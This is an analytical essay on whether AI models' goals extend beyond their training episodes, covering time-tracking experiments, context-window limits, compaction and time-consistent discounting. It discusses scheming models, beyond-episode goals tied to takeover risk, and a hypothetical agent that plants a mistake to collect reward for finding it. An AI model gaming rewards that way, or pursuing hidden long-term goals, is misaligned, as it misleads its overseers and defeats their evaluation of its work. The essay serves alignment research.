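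The step numbers in this plan came from the researchers. Their decoder had ten slots, one for each of the next ten steps, and learned to fill each slot from the same hidden states. This shows that the hidden states contain information about later moves, but not that the model represents those moves as "step 4" or "step 5". The researchers cut off attempts that took more than one and a half times the shortest possible number of steps, but the instructions to the model didn't mention this, so the model had no deadline to represent. The researchers also didn't probe for one.

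Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's moves by patching in hidden states from a run in which the agent or the goal was in a different position. Patching a single layer never changed the action in 456 attempts, while patching every layer at once always did. The goal's position must therefore affect the model's choices through many layers together. If the goal's end date were also represented across many layers, an experiment that altered only one could miss it.

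### What would count as an end date

The evidence supports the conclusion that networks encode time. It does not support the conclusion that their goals are bounded by it. One can write a goal that extends over time as

U = Σ_t m(t)·u(s_t)

where u(s_t) is how good the state of the world is at step t and m(t) is how much that step matters. A within-episode goal is one where m(t) is zero for every step after the episode ends. The probes described here recover facts about t, such as how many tokens remain or whether an outcome is near or distant. None of them measures m(t) for the model's own goals.

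We also cannot infer m(t) from the presence of a clock in the network. Suppose the coding agent knows that its session will end at step 20. An agent that cares only about step 20 needs this knowledge to finish in time. One that cares about the program for years to come needs it just as much, because step 20 is its last chance to add a safeguard, so a probe would find the same countdown in both agents.

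An intervention could distinguish an agent that cares about the program's state when the session ends from one that cares about its state at step 30. In the earlier example with the more expensive safeguard, an agent that cared about step 20 would leave the safeguard out, and one that cared about step 30 would add it. Suppose researchers found where the network encodes the end of the session and changed the encoded value from step 20 to step 30. If the agent cares only about the program's state when the session ends, it should start adding the safeguard. If it cared about step 30 all along, it should add the safeguard before and after the change. A random edit of the same size should have no such effect. None of the studies described here ran a test like this. The time-aware robots of Pardo and colleagues would be a natural place to start, because researchers already know which input carries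 the time.

Finding nothing in such a test wouldn't prove that the agent's goal was unlimited, because the network might encode the end date in a form that linear probes miss. In the grid experiment, a linear probe identified 39% of the squares correctly, while a small neural network identified 76%. A goal can also stop at the end of an episode without any date attached, as when a model's only goal is to answer honestly. Most of these experiments used models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The gap between Qwen3-4B and the frontier models on the investment prompts suggests that larger systems may handle deadlines differently.

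The test also assumes that the network encodes the end of the episode. Merzouk and colleagues used probes to show that a model can forecast the end of its own answer. But the episode may end well after the answer, if training counts later consequences, or partway through it, and the model's input may not indicate which.

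## Whether a model can tell when an episode ends

A goal about the state of the world can stop mattering when an episode ends only if something in the model tracks that ending, or a signal that usually coincides with it. For the coding agent, the signal could be handing over its program, reaching a certain number of turns, or receiving a message that time is up. But a signal that coincides with the episode's end throughout training may no longer do so later, when the agent works in a new setting or developers change how they score it.

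### Model time and calendar time

Carlsmith, in *Two sources of beyond-episode goals*, treats this question as a general uncertainty about how far a model's goals will reach. An episode in his sense covers a stretch of calendar time, but a model that doesn't yet understand its own situation has little reason to think in those terms. If it needs a notion of time at all, it will probably use the units of its own work, such as steps in a simulated environment, tokens it reads and writes, or passes through the network. These units of model time don't convert into seconds at a fixed rate, because developers may pause training or run a simulation at different speeds, and a user may go to lunch between two consecutive messages.

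One of Carlsmith's examples is a personal assistant that learns to finish its tasks within 100 clicks or keystrokes, because training allows that many per episode. Suppose each click takes a second in training, the grader scores the result after 100 seconds, and the assistant comes to care only about what happens within its 100 clicks. A company then uses it to file permit applications, where each click sends a form to an office that replies the next day. The 100 clicks now take 100 days, so from its first click the assistant has a reason to plan for outcomes three months away, although its training episodes lasted less than two minutes. With a budget of 200 clicks, its horizon would be longer than the six months in Carlsmith's takeover example.

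The mismatch can also shorten a goal's reach. If clicks take a tenth of a second, the same budget of 100 clicks covers ten seconds. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals more likely. A within-episode goal can't extend past a particular moment in calendar time, and a limit in clicks or tokens doesn't guarantee that it won't. If a model has no clear sense of time while its goals form, those goals may have no time limit at all. Carlsmith also worries that his emphasis on episodes makes them seem a more natural unit for a model's motives than they are.

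His argument is somewhat weaker when the same count determines the end of the episode. If the grader waits for the hundredth click, a slow office lengthens both the episode and the assistant's horizon, and they still end together. The mismatch matters when scoring happens at a fixed time, or when the assistant has left training and there is no grader. With a score after one week and one click a day, the assistant would still care about clicks for 93 days after being scored.

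### Tokens and seconds

Language models have trouble estimating how long even their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, points out that 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home computer, and that the model can't tell which of these applies. When models predicted how long they would take on 68 tasks, the median estimate was about six times too long for GPT-5 and 3.6 times too long for GPT-4o. In 11 pairs of tasks where the one that sounded harder finished sooner, GPT-5 correctly picked the slower task only twice, seemingly because it judged by difficulty.

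Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, are more optimistic. They suggest that models can infer elapsed time from the length of a text:

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token

Text length is a better guide to elapsed time for a model's own output than for a user's messages, because a user may spend ten minutes on one sentence or paste in a long document in a second. Wang and colleagues showed six models pairs of conversations and asked which reply had taken longer to generate. Without timestamps, the models were right 67 to 92% of the time. When timestamps contradicted the lengths of the replies, the two smallest models followed the timestamps 27% and 48% of the time, while two reasoning models did so at least 98% of the time. However, in the version without timestamps, the researchers told the models that every reply came from the same model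 at a constant speed. The longer reply was therefore always the right answer, and a model could identify it without any information about its own speed.

### Negotiating against a clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether models act on a deadline measured in seconds. Two copies of a model negotiated a job offer, one as the manager and one as the candidate. They had to agree on seven issues, including salary and holidays, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud at 150 words a minute, and both copies knew this.

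The main experiments used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time. The agents closed 12 of 300 deals when they were told the time limit only at the start, and 97 of 300 when every turn also showed the seconds remaining. The offers were about equally good in both versions and the conversations had about the same number of words, but the agents accepted offers more often when they could see the countdown.

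With a limit in turns instead of seconds, the same model closed 98 to 100% of deals. The limits ranged from five to nine turns, and in all five negotiations that failed, one agent deliberately walked away. The timed negotiations averaged about seven messages, so those agents had a similar number of chances to agree. A likely explanation is that a model can count turns in the transcript but has to estimate seconds. If so, an end point set in turns would be much easier for a model to learn than one set in seconds. Sehgal and colleagues call this a diagnostic contrast, not a matched test, because a turn limit changes the problem in other ways. For example, longer messages use up more of the available time under a limit in seconds, but do not reduce the number of turns left under a turn limit.

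The paper's follow-up experiments complicate the explanation. In one, every turn included a fixed reminder to act urgently because the deadline was approaching. This led to more deals than the countdown did, although it contained no information about how much time was left. The countdown may therefore help partly by prompting the agents to compromise. Repeating the original time limit at every turn raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's share of deals only from 2.3% to 6.7%, compared with 23% for the countdown, and slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's.

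Sehgal and colleagues also instructed agents to work out the remaining time themselves by estimating the number of words so far and dividing by 2.5 words per second. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each percentage is based on 300 negotiations.

| Model | Time limit stated once | Instruction to calculate the time left | Countdown at every turn |
|---|---|---|---|
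| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

The transcript already contained the information the agents needed for this calculation. GPT-5.1-chat-latest could apparently find the deadline, but it rarely acted on it until it was told to do the calculation. The same instruction did not help GPT-5-mini. In the original experiment, the countdown made a statistically significant difference in only five of the ten model configurations. Some of the others closed almost no deals with or without it, so we can't learn much from them about how models handle time.

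### Games with a known last round

An episode boundary measured in turns can change a model's behaviour abruptly. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models play games such as the prisoner's dilemma and stated the number of rounds in the prompt. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores more in any one round by defecting, whatever the other player does. The only selfish reason to cooperate is that the other player may respond in later rounds, so a selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the last round.

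Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than 54% of cases in each of the first nine rounds, then never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, and GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Smaller models may not use their position in the game at all. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when a game might continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed length, but did not change its behaviour as the last round approached. Models with fewer parameters played the same way in both versions.

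Gemini 3 Pro evidently tracks the last round, but this doesn't show that its goal ends there. A model whose goal was to get as many points as possible over all time would also defect in round ten if it believed that its choice wouldn't affect later games. As with the gold coins, the later points would add the same constant to both options. Affonso's design also can't show whether Claude cooperates because it values cooperation for its own sake or just because it doesn't reason backwards from the end of the game.

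### Working for as long as requested

More recent evidence comes from agents that could look at a clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) assembled 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, office work, programming and automated research. They asked three agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, to work on each task in three separate runs, each for a stated length of time. The requested times for a task were usually a factor of four apart, such as 1.25, 5 and 20 minutes, and the longest across all tasks was 60 hours.

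| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Increase in working time when the request was 16 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 1.9 times |

Fable overran 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko conclude that it mostly takes as long as the task needs, whatever the user asks for. The two OpenAI models ran in OpenAI's agent software and Fable ran in Anthropic's, but most of the difference remained when the researchers swapped Fable's and Astra's software on a smaller set of tasks.

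For an agent that stops on completion, the boundary is its own judgement that the work is done. That judgement may track the end of a training episode better than a clock would. In many coding sessions, the agent submits its program when it judges the work done, and submission triggers the scoring. Relying on this judgement also avoids the conversion problem in Carlsmith's example, because the point at which an application is finished doesn't depend on whether each click takes a second or a day. The judgement is less useful for work with no obvious end. On open-ended tasks, such as improving an algorithm's score, asking Fable to work 16 times longer made it work about 8.5 times longer, compared with only about 1.6 times longer on other tasks.

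Completing a task seems to affect the behavior of even an agent that keeps track of time well. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra had finished a practical task on schedule. In 11 it was still doing productive work near the end, in 24 it was rechecking earlier work, and in 14 it had gone to sleep after apparently finishing. Those 14 sessions ended according to the clock, but Astra had already stopped working, whereas Bostrom's paperclip AI would have used the remaining time to recount its paperclips.

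These agents still depend heavily on external time cues. In one run, Fable had 75 seconds to answer a chemistry question. It thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock, then tried to pace itself to the 75-second limit and answered after 15 minutes. It had apparently started counting when it first checked the time. In another experiment, agents estimated how long a finished run had taken. Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07 when the transcript included its usual timestamps and 5.4 when it didn't. Without timestamps, the other two agents' estimates were typically off by a factor of about 2.6.

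Counting steps can partly replace a clock. In a preliminary study with Anthropic's agent software, the number of visible events in a transcript correlated with running time at 0.91, slightly better than the agent's own estimates did. In OpenAI's software, the correlation was only 0.52. A limit that a model learns in steps could therefore match a length of time closely in one set-up and only loosely in another.

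### Information that goes out of date

Time also passes between messages, when a language model isn't running. If a user asks for a share price and asks again ten seconds later, the first answer may do, but after an hour the agent should look it up again. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a dataset of such cases with 76 scenarios, ranging from stock markets to published regulations. Human annotators judged whether an agent should answer from the conversation so far or use a tool for fresh information. The researchers tested 18 models on the cases where the annotators clearly preferred one or the other.

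Guessing would score 50%, and no model scored much above 55% without timestamps or above 65% with a timestamp on every message. With timestamps, most models used their tools more often, even when the old information was still good. The Qwen3 models cited a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4% of cases. Models looked things up more often in longer conversations, whether or not they had timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of turns as a rough measure of how old their information is.

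A general reminder that time passes had almost no effect, but training on some of the scenarios greatly improved how small models handled the others. The weakness therefore seems to come from what training has rewarded so far, much as the agents trained by Lamb and colleagues ignored a visible budget until exceeding it reduced their reward. Developers who want agents to handle bookings or trading have a commercial reason to train the weakness away, so models will probably become better at noticing when deadlines fall.

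### Boundaries that models can and can't see

Developers already show many agents when their work will end. The system in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) updates an agent each time it has used another tenth of its budget, orders it to finish when the budget is nearly gone, and gives it a command to submit its answer. In *W&D* (2026), a research agent sees a countdown and, when it reaches its turn limit, gets a message that it must give a final answer. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that displays the remaining allowance for each tool at every step. These displays guide agents in use, but Lamb and colleagues showed agents similar ones during training.

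The wording of a task can also reveal when an episode will end. In one environment, Lamb and colleagues opened every task with the same instruction, in which a supervisor addresses a "super intelligent AI Assistant". A model that has worked through thousands of these tasks could learn to recognise the opening and associate it with how such runs usually end. Recognising a test would also help if tests tend to end at submission. A model may also have internal cues, such as the forecast of its remaining answer that Merzouk and colleagues found, or a sense of how full its context window is. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko mention a public investigation that reported agents trying to find out when their runs would end.

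All of these cues show when the agent's work ends, but the grader may run its tests long afterward. Developers can also hide cut-offs. In *AgentTime*, the agent could not reach the timer or the grader, and each task had an unannounced cut-off at twice the longest requested time. Forty-one runs reached that cut-off.

If an agent can't tell when its episode ends, training can encourage it to look further ahead than the episode requires. Suppose the grader tests the coding agent's program at handover in 70% of sessions and the following morning in the other 30%. The program has a 0.20 chance of failing overnight unless the agent takes a precaution that subtracts 0.05 from its reward. If the agent can't tell the sessions apart, the precaution gains it 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 on average, which is more than the 0.05 it loses. Training then favours the precaution in every session, including the 70% in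 which nothing after handover affects the reward. If the agent is told when the test will happen, training favours the precaution only before morning tests and penalises it otherwise.

The agent in the first case might take the precaution in case the grader waits until morning, or because it wants the program to keep running overnight. Both motives earn the same reward. This gives some support to Carlsmith's view that uncertainty about time favours longer-term goals, though for a different reason than his. But it depends on how often the grader waits. If the grader waited until morning in only 10% of sessions, the precaution would gain 0.02 in reward on average but lose 0.05, and training would teach the agent to skip it.

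### Keeping to a deadline and still caring

Keeping to a limit doesn't show that a model stops caring about what happens beyond it, and the same is true of the budgets that Lamb and colleagues set. The agents in the negotiation experiment scored points only for the terms of the deal, so their behaviour couldn't show whether they cared about anything after the deadline. When Astra stops work after exactly an hour, it has followed an instruction that limited its working time but didn't specify how much the result should matter in the second hour.

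Poor timekeeping doesn't show that a model has a long-term goal either. Fable often stopped well before the requested time, which an agent trying to keep improving its work would be unlikely to do. Its goal might have concerned only the result at that moment, or it might have been to make the result last, and Fable found nothing more to do.

The test with the coding agent's more expensive safeguard could help distinguish these possibilities, even without editing the network. Researchers could announce that the grader will check the program at step 20, then move the announced check to step 30 and see whether the agent's choice changes. But this works only if the agent takes in the announcement and acts on it. Many models in the negotiation and TicToc experiments failed to do this with the time information they had.

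## Whether the context window limits what a model's goals concern

A language model works from the text in its context window, which holds a fixed number of tokens, and it has no memory of a conversation that has dropped out of the window. This limit doesn't depend on the model's sense of time. A limit on what the model can remember doesn't necessarily limit what its goals concern. If it did, nothing beyond the window could matter to the model, and its goals would all end there without anyone having to teach it a deadline.

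The premise about memory is roughly right, but the conclusion about goals doesn't follow from it. What an agent can remember, what it can affect and what it cares about are separate matters, and a limit on one needn't limit the others.

### The person who writes a will

People who write wills know they will remember nothing after they die, but they still care who gets the house. The will gives them some influence over a period they won't experience. If a fire destroys it and they have no time to write another, they lose that influence but presumably still care.

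The coding agent is in a similar position when its session ends. It will remember nothing about the program, but the program will keep running on the customer's computer, so the agent's work will affect what happens next year. The agent can also represent next year, because its parameters hold much general knowledge about the world. A short memory limits the information it can use, and a lack of influence would limit which actions are worth taking, but we can't infer from either limit how much weight its goal gives to the program working next year.

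If a user's request appears only in the conversation and drops out of the context window before anyone records it, the model can no longer pursue it. But the same parameters run in every window, so any goal that training has built into them is still present when the next session starts.

### Whether an idle concern would last

The best reply is that training might not produce or preserve such a concern. Parents who write wills to provide for their children have usually spent decades making decisions for their children's sake, but training adjusts a model only on the basis of what it does inside its context windows. If concern for later events never changes what the model does there, training has no basis for strengthening it. Redwood Research makes a similar point about scheming. A schemer needs the extra reasoning that it should seek high scores only while they serve its long-term goal.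 If that reasoning is never used in training, it might atrophy and leave a model that just seeks high scores.

This is a good argument against a wish about the year 2050 that has nothing to do with the model's work. It is less convincing against "the program works", because that goal guides the coding agent all the time. Concern for next year would follow from the goal's having no end date, rather than being a separate, idle part of it. If nothing in training depended on an added clause such as "but only until the window is full", that clause would be just as idle and might atrophy too. The reply therefore depends on whether the extra structure is the concern for later times or the time limit, which is what Carlsmith and his critics disagree about.

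The reply also assumes that training never gives a model a reason to act for the sake of a later context window. Whether that is true depends on how developers handle tasks that don't fit in one window.

### How work continues in a new window

The most common method is compaction, which replaces old text with a summary. In the version that Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes, it works like this:

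1. The conversation grows until it approaches a set number of tokens, or until the developer's software asks for a summary.
2. Claude writes a summary of the older turns.
3. The summary takes the place of those turns. Developers can keep the most recent turns word for word.
4. The model carries on from the shortened history, and the process repeats when the history gets long again.

OpenAI's version also starts when the text passes a threshold, but it produces an opaque item instead of a readable summary. According to OpenAI's *Compaction*, this item carries the necessary context into the next window, and people aren't meant to interpret it, so developers can't simply read it to check which aims the model has carried over.

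Context editing removes text without summarising it. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, the software clears old tool results, or the model's reasoning from earlier turns, before the prompt reaches Claude. If the coding agent read a long file two hours ago, the software can remove the file's contents and keep the conversation around them.

Memory files preserve information outside the context window. Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced a tool that lets Claude create, read, update and delete files in a directory that persists between conversations. In Anthropic's own tests of long searches, context editing improved performance by 29%, and adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%.

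Developers can also clear the window completely and have a fresh copy of the model start from a handover document or the project's files. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests that this sometimes works better than compaction, because the latest Claude models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files. The guide's sample progress file for a coding project records what the agent fixed in its third session, names the failing test to investigate next, and warns against removing tests. A model that reads this file in a later window gets a task and a rule as well as facts.

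Carlsmith suggests that a model might reflect on its habits and settle on a long-term goal. A memory file like this could carry that conclusion into later sessions without further training. Redwood Research raises this possibility for models that think about their own values during deployment, and notes that any changes might spread to other copies through memory banks or shared context.

None of these methods gives the model complete recall. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that discarding tokens is often irreversible, and that it is hard to know in advance which ones later turns will need. The company's hosted agent service therefore stores a log of the whole session outside the window, and the agent's software can fetch parts of it when they become relevant. For an agent with this access, the window limits how much it can consult at one time more than what it can eventually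 find out.

### Windows, transcripts and episodes

An episode is the set of actions that share a reward. It need not match a transcript, and neither has to match a context window. The table shows how the three can differ for a coding agent.

| Set-up | Windows | Transcripts | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short session with one score at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A short session, then a check of the agent's own work with a separate reward | 1 | 1 | 2 |
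| A long project that the software compacts twice, with one score at the end | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Twelve short sessions whose combined work gets one score | 12 | 12 | 1 |

So even if a model's concern ended with its window, it might not have a within-episode goal. Suppose that, in the session with two episodes, the self-check earns 0.5 for finding a real mistake, and a mistake lowers the original work's score by 0.1. An agent that wants as much reward as possible before the window closes would plant an obvious mistake and then find it, for a net gain of 0.4. Training credits the original work only with its own score, so it penalises the planted mistake. The agent's goal extends beyond the first episode, even though everything it cares about happens in one window.

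In the long project, the episode outlasts the window, and training can reward an agent for helping a later window. Suppose the agent's first window is nearly full. Writing a careful note for the next one uses tokens, which lowers its reward by 0.02, but raises the chance of finishing the project from 0.5 to 0.8. If a single final score covers both windows and finishing is worth 1, the note raises expected reward by 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. If developers instead score each window separately on the work done in it, the note only lowers the first window's reward by 0.02. With the shared score, training therefore reinforces acting for the sake of events beyond the current window, so a concern with those events affects the agent's reward.

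Some developers now train models on work of this kind. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) announced a coding model, the company's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows". When a session nears the context limit, the model compacts its history and continues in a fresh window, repeating this until the task is done. OpenAI reported that the model could work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task and had worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. The announcement doesn't explain how training assigned reward. If a single score covered the whole task, the episode spanned many windows. If each window had its own score, the model could have learned to write good summaries only if developers rewarded the summaries themselves.

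Models now routinely do work that outlasts a single context window. Anthropic reports that its latest models are particularly good at saving their state and continuing in a new window, and it describes autonomous runs of Claude Fable 5 that last for hours. Even so, training rewards a model for caring about later windows only if they come before the final score.

### Context anxiety

In September 2025 Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Marcu (2025), in *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5*, wrote that the model behaved differently enough to make Cognition rethink Devin's design. Cognition's longer post, *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*, gives the details. For example, the model seemed to keep track of how full its context window was, and it changed how it worked as the window filled.

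Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, a news report for *Fortune*, wrote that Cognition found that as Sonnet 4.5 approached its context limit, it summarised its progress without being asked and made quicker decisions in order to finish. Its estimates of how many tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low, so it sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished when it had plenty of space. People started calling this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name doesn't show that the model felt anything.

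Cognition's remedy was to enable a version of the model with a million-token window but stop each session at 200,000 tokens. The model then appeared to have ample room, and the shortcuts disappeared. The hurry therefore depended on the model's estimate of its limit rather than on where the session would actually stop.

Anthropic had the same problem in its own software for long coding projects. Compaction wasn't enough, because the model kept its shortened history and could still wrap up early. The company's engineers instead cleared the context window and handed the work to a fresh copy of the model, which used more tokens and added delay and complexity.

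### Shortage of space or end of concern

This behaviour is consistent with two kinds of goal. The model's goal might be for the program to work in the long run, with the context window limiting how much it can do towards that, as closing time limits somebody doing research in a library. Or its goal might concern only what it completes before reaching the limit.

Hurrying is consistent with both readings. Suppose the coding agent believes its context window is nearly full. It can rush, with a 0.60 chance of producing a working program before the limit, or stop and write a careful note. If the work continues in another window, the note gives a 0.90 chance of eventually producing a working program. If nobody continues the work, the note achieves nothing.

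| What the agent wants | What it expects after the limit | Value of rushing | Value of writing the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working program before the window is full | Either | 0.60 | 0 |
| A working program, however long it takes | Another window | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| A working program, however long it takes | Nothing | 0.60 | 0 |

An agent with a lasting goal therefore also rushes if it thinks its work will stop at the limit. To tell the two readings apart, one has to know or change what the agent expects to happen next. Cognition's remedy of extra room doesn't help here, because it removes the reason to hurry whether the limit is a shortage of space or the end of everything the agent cares about.

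The model's notes are more informative. According to Kellogg's summary of Cognition's findings in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* (2025), the model summarises aggressively near the end of its window and writes its thoughts and observations to files. Nolan also reports that the note-taking was more noticeable near the limit. An agent that cared only about the current window would have little reason to use its last tokens on notes for another one, so the notes favour the view that the model was short of space and had a goal that extended beyond the window. This evidence isn't strong, because the notes may have helped with work in the current window, or the model may have been writing a final report for its user.

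Anthropic's experience with compaction points slightly the other way. If the model had a lasting goal and knew that compaction would let it continue, it should have stopped hurrying, but it may not have known or believed this. Anthropic now advises developers who use compaction or memory files to tell the model about them, since Claude may otherwise try to wrap up near the limit. In its suggested prompt, Anthropic explains that the software will compact the window so that work can continue indefinitely. If that explanation changes the model's behaviour, the model was probably treating the limit as a shortage of space. But Anthropic also uses the prompt to tell the model never to stop a task early, so a model whose concern ended at the limit might also keep working.

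A cleaner experiment would tell some agents only that another window will follow, order others only to keep working, and give a third group neither message. Researchers would compare how often each group rushed and how useful its notes were in the next window. If the information alone made agents stop rushing and write better notes, their concern would have to extend at least into the next window. The result still wouldn't show what they wanted to happen after the episode, which might end with that window or go on for ten more.

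Habit could also explain much of the behaviour. If many training runs stopped when the window was full, unfinished work would have earned no reward and wrapping up early would have earned some, whatever the model's goals were. Lamb and colleagues produced a similar effect when they penalised agents for exceeding a budget. The model also communicated through files and prepared for compaction, which led Kellogg to suspect that Anthropic had trained it on the working methods of Claude Code, the company's coding software. A model could learn all these habits without representing any end date for its goals.

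### What happened in later models

An engineer at Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 had largely lost the tendency to wrap up early, so the engineer dropped the resets and let the model build whole applications in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic later went further, writing that the behaviour was gone and that the resets had become "dead weight".

That may be too strong for Claude models in general. Anthropic's current guide still warns of early wrapping up, and lists Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as models that track their remaining context space. The prompting advice for Fable 5 tells developers to avoid showing it explicit counts of the tokens left or, if their software has to show a count, to add that the model has ample room and should continue. However, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story from July 2026, presents Cognition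 as trusting Fable 5 to work through the night. A company's own customer stories are not neutral evidence, but Cognition originally reported the problem.

These are developers' impressions and product advice, and nobody has published a controlled comparison of the models on this point. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a finite window by itself makes a model stop caring, or even hurry, at the limit, because Opus 4.5 had a finite window too. Each time the software compacts the text, the limit also moves further away, so a model that cared only about what happened before the limit would keep having more of the future to care about.

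## Fixed deadlines and rolling horizons

A bound on what an agent cares about can stay fixed or keep receding, as the limit of a compacted context window does. Someone who cares about a website until the end of Friday has a fixed deadline. Someone who always cares about the next 24 hours has a rolling horizon. When Friday begins, both people care about the same period. An hour later, the person with the fixed deadline has 23 hours left to care about, while the person with the rolling horizon still has 24.

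The difference shows up in the weights. The earlier formula for a goal that extends over time, U = Σ_t m(t)·u(s_t), used m(t) for how much step t matters. For a rolling horizon, the weight also has to depend on when the agent is deciding. Write m_k(t) for the weight that an agent gives on day k to what happens on day t. With a fixed deadline at day D, the weights are

m_k(t) = 1 if t ≤ D, and 0 if t > D

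With a rolling horizon that reaches H days ahead, they are

m_k(t) = 1 if t ≤ k + H, and 0 if t > k + H

Only the rolling horizon depends on the present day, k. Finite-horizon value functions can serve either kind of goal. An agent that uses v(s, T − t), the value with T − t steps left, works to a fixed deadline, while one that always uses v(s, 50) looks fifty steps ahead however much time has passed.

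### A harvest that never comes

Suppose an agent can harvest a crop once, on a day of its choice. The crop keeps growing, so a harvest on day t is worth t + 1. Compare an agent that has a fixed deadline of day 2 with one whose rolling horizon covers today and the next two days. On day 0 both give full weight to days 0, 1 and 2 and no weight to later days, so both plan to harvest on day 2.

| Today | Best day to harvest, with the fixed deadline | Best day to harvest, with the rolling horizon |
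|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 2, worth 3 | Day 2, worth 3 |
| Day 1 | Day 2, worth 3 | Day 3, worth 4 |
| Day 2 | Day 2, worth 3 | Day 4, worth 5 |
| Day 3 | Already harvested | Day 5, worth 6 |

The agent with the deadline carries out its plan and gets 3. The agent with the rolling horizon changes its plan every morning without learning anything that would justify the change, so it never harvests and gets nothing.

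The fault in the agent with the rolling horizon is that it has a best plan on day 0, could carry it out, and drops it on day 1. Endless delay can occur without this fault. An agent that has no time limit and gives every day the same weight might also never harvest, but because waiting one more day is always better, no day is best and it never has a best plan to abandon.

The same problem occurs even when the reward for waiting is bounded. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, describe a similar choice in which the reward for stopping is 1/2 at first, then 2/3, then 3/4, and always stays below 1. An agent that looks only at the current step and the next one always waits for the slightly larger reward, so it gets nothing. They contrast it with an agent that discounts the future by a constant factor γ per step, which does stop. In the harvest example with γ at 0.7, harvesting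 on days 0 to 3 is worth 1, 1.40, 1.47 and 1.37 as seen from day 0. This agent therefore plans to harvest on day 2, and it reaches the same conclusion when it reconsiders on days 1 and 2.

### When an agent keeps to its plan

An agent is dynamically consistent, or time-consistent, if it will later still want to carry out the plan it now thinks best, provided nothing unexpected happens. In the classic analysis, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a spending plan will stick to it. He distinguished two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. The weight someone gives to drinking champagne on 26 September might depend on how many weeks away that is, or on the date itself, because it is their birthday. A weight that depends only on the date stays the same as the day approaches, but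 one that depends on the delay may change, and the plan may change with it.

Strotz showed that weights based on distance in time leave plans intact only if the weights fall at a constant rate. With a constant rate, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. A person who decided in 1956 how to divide their spending between those two years has no reason to change the division when 1957 arrives.

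Lattimore and Hutter generalise this to weights that can change with time in any way. The agent is consistent in every possible environment exactly when, for each day k, there is a positive number α_k such that

m_k(t) = α_k·m_0(t) for every day t from k onwards

An agent keeps its plan if the weights it gives to different days all change by the same factor, because this doesn't change which option is best. If the ratio between two days' weights does change, the agent will reverse some choice between a reward on one day and a reward on the other.

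A fixed deadline meets the condition, with α_k equal to 1, because the weights of the remaining days never change. The rolling horizon fails it because it gives day 3 a weight of 0 on day 0 and a weight of 1 on day 1, and no multiple of 0 is 1.

The constant-rate weights also meet the condition, but they never reach zero, so a goal with these weights has no end date.

### What each bound gives up

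Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Stationarity: on any given day, the ranking of two dated payments stays the same if both payments move by the same number of days.
- Time invariance: the ranking depends on how far away the payments are, and not on the calendar date when the agent ranks them. Halevy describes this as measuring by a stopwatch.
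- Time consistency: the ranking of two payments on given dates stays the same whenever the agent ranks them.

He proved that any two of these imply the third. The harvest agents show how one can hold without the others. On day 0, both agents prefer a payment of 4 on day 2 to a payment of 3 on day 1. If each payment comes a day later, both prefer 3 on day 2 to 4 on day 3, because they give day 3 no weight. This reversal means that neither agent's preferences are stationary.

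On day 1, the agent with the deadline still prefers 3 on day 2 to 4 on day 3, so it is consistent. But its preferences aren't time-invariant, because it now prefers 3 in one day to 4 in two days, and on day 0 it preferred the 4. The agent with the rolling horizon prefers 4 in two days to 3 in one day on both day 0 and day 1, so its preferences are time-invariant. However, on day 0 it preferred 3 on day 2 to 4 on day 3, and on day 1 it has reversed that preference.

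| Weights | Stationarity | Time invariance | Time consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Rolling horizon | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Constant-rate discounting, with no end date | Kept | Kept | Kept |

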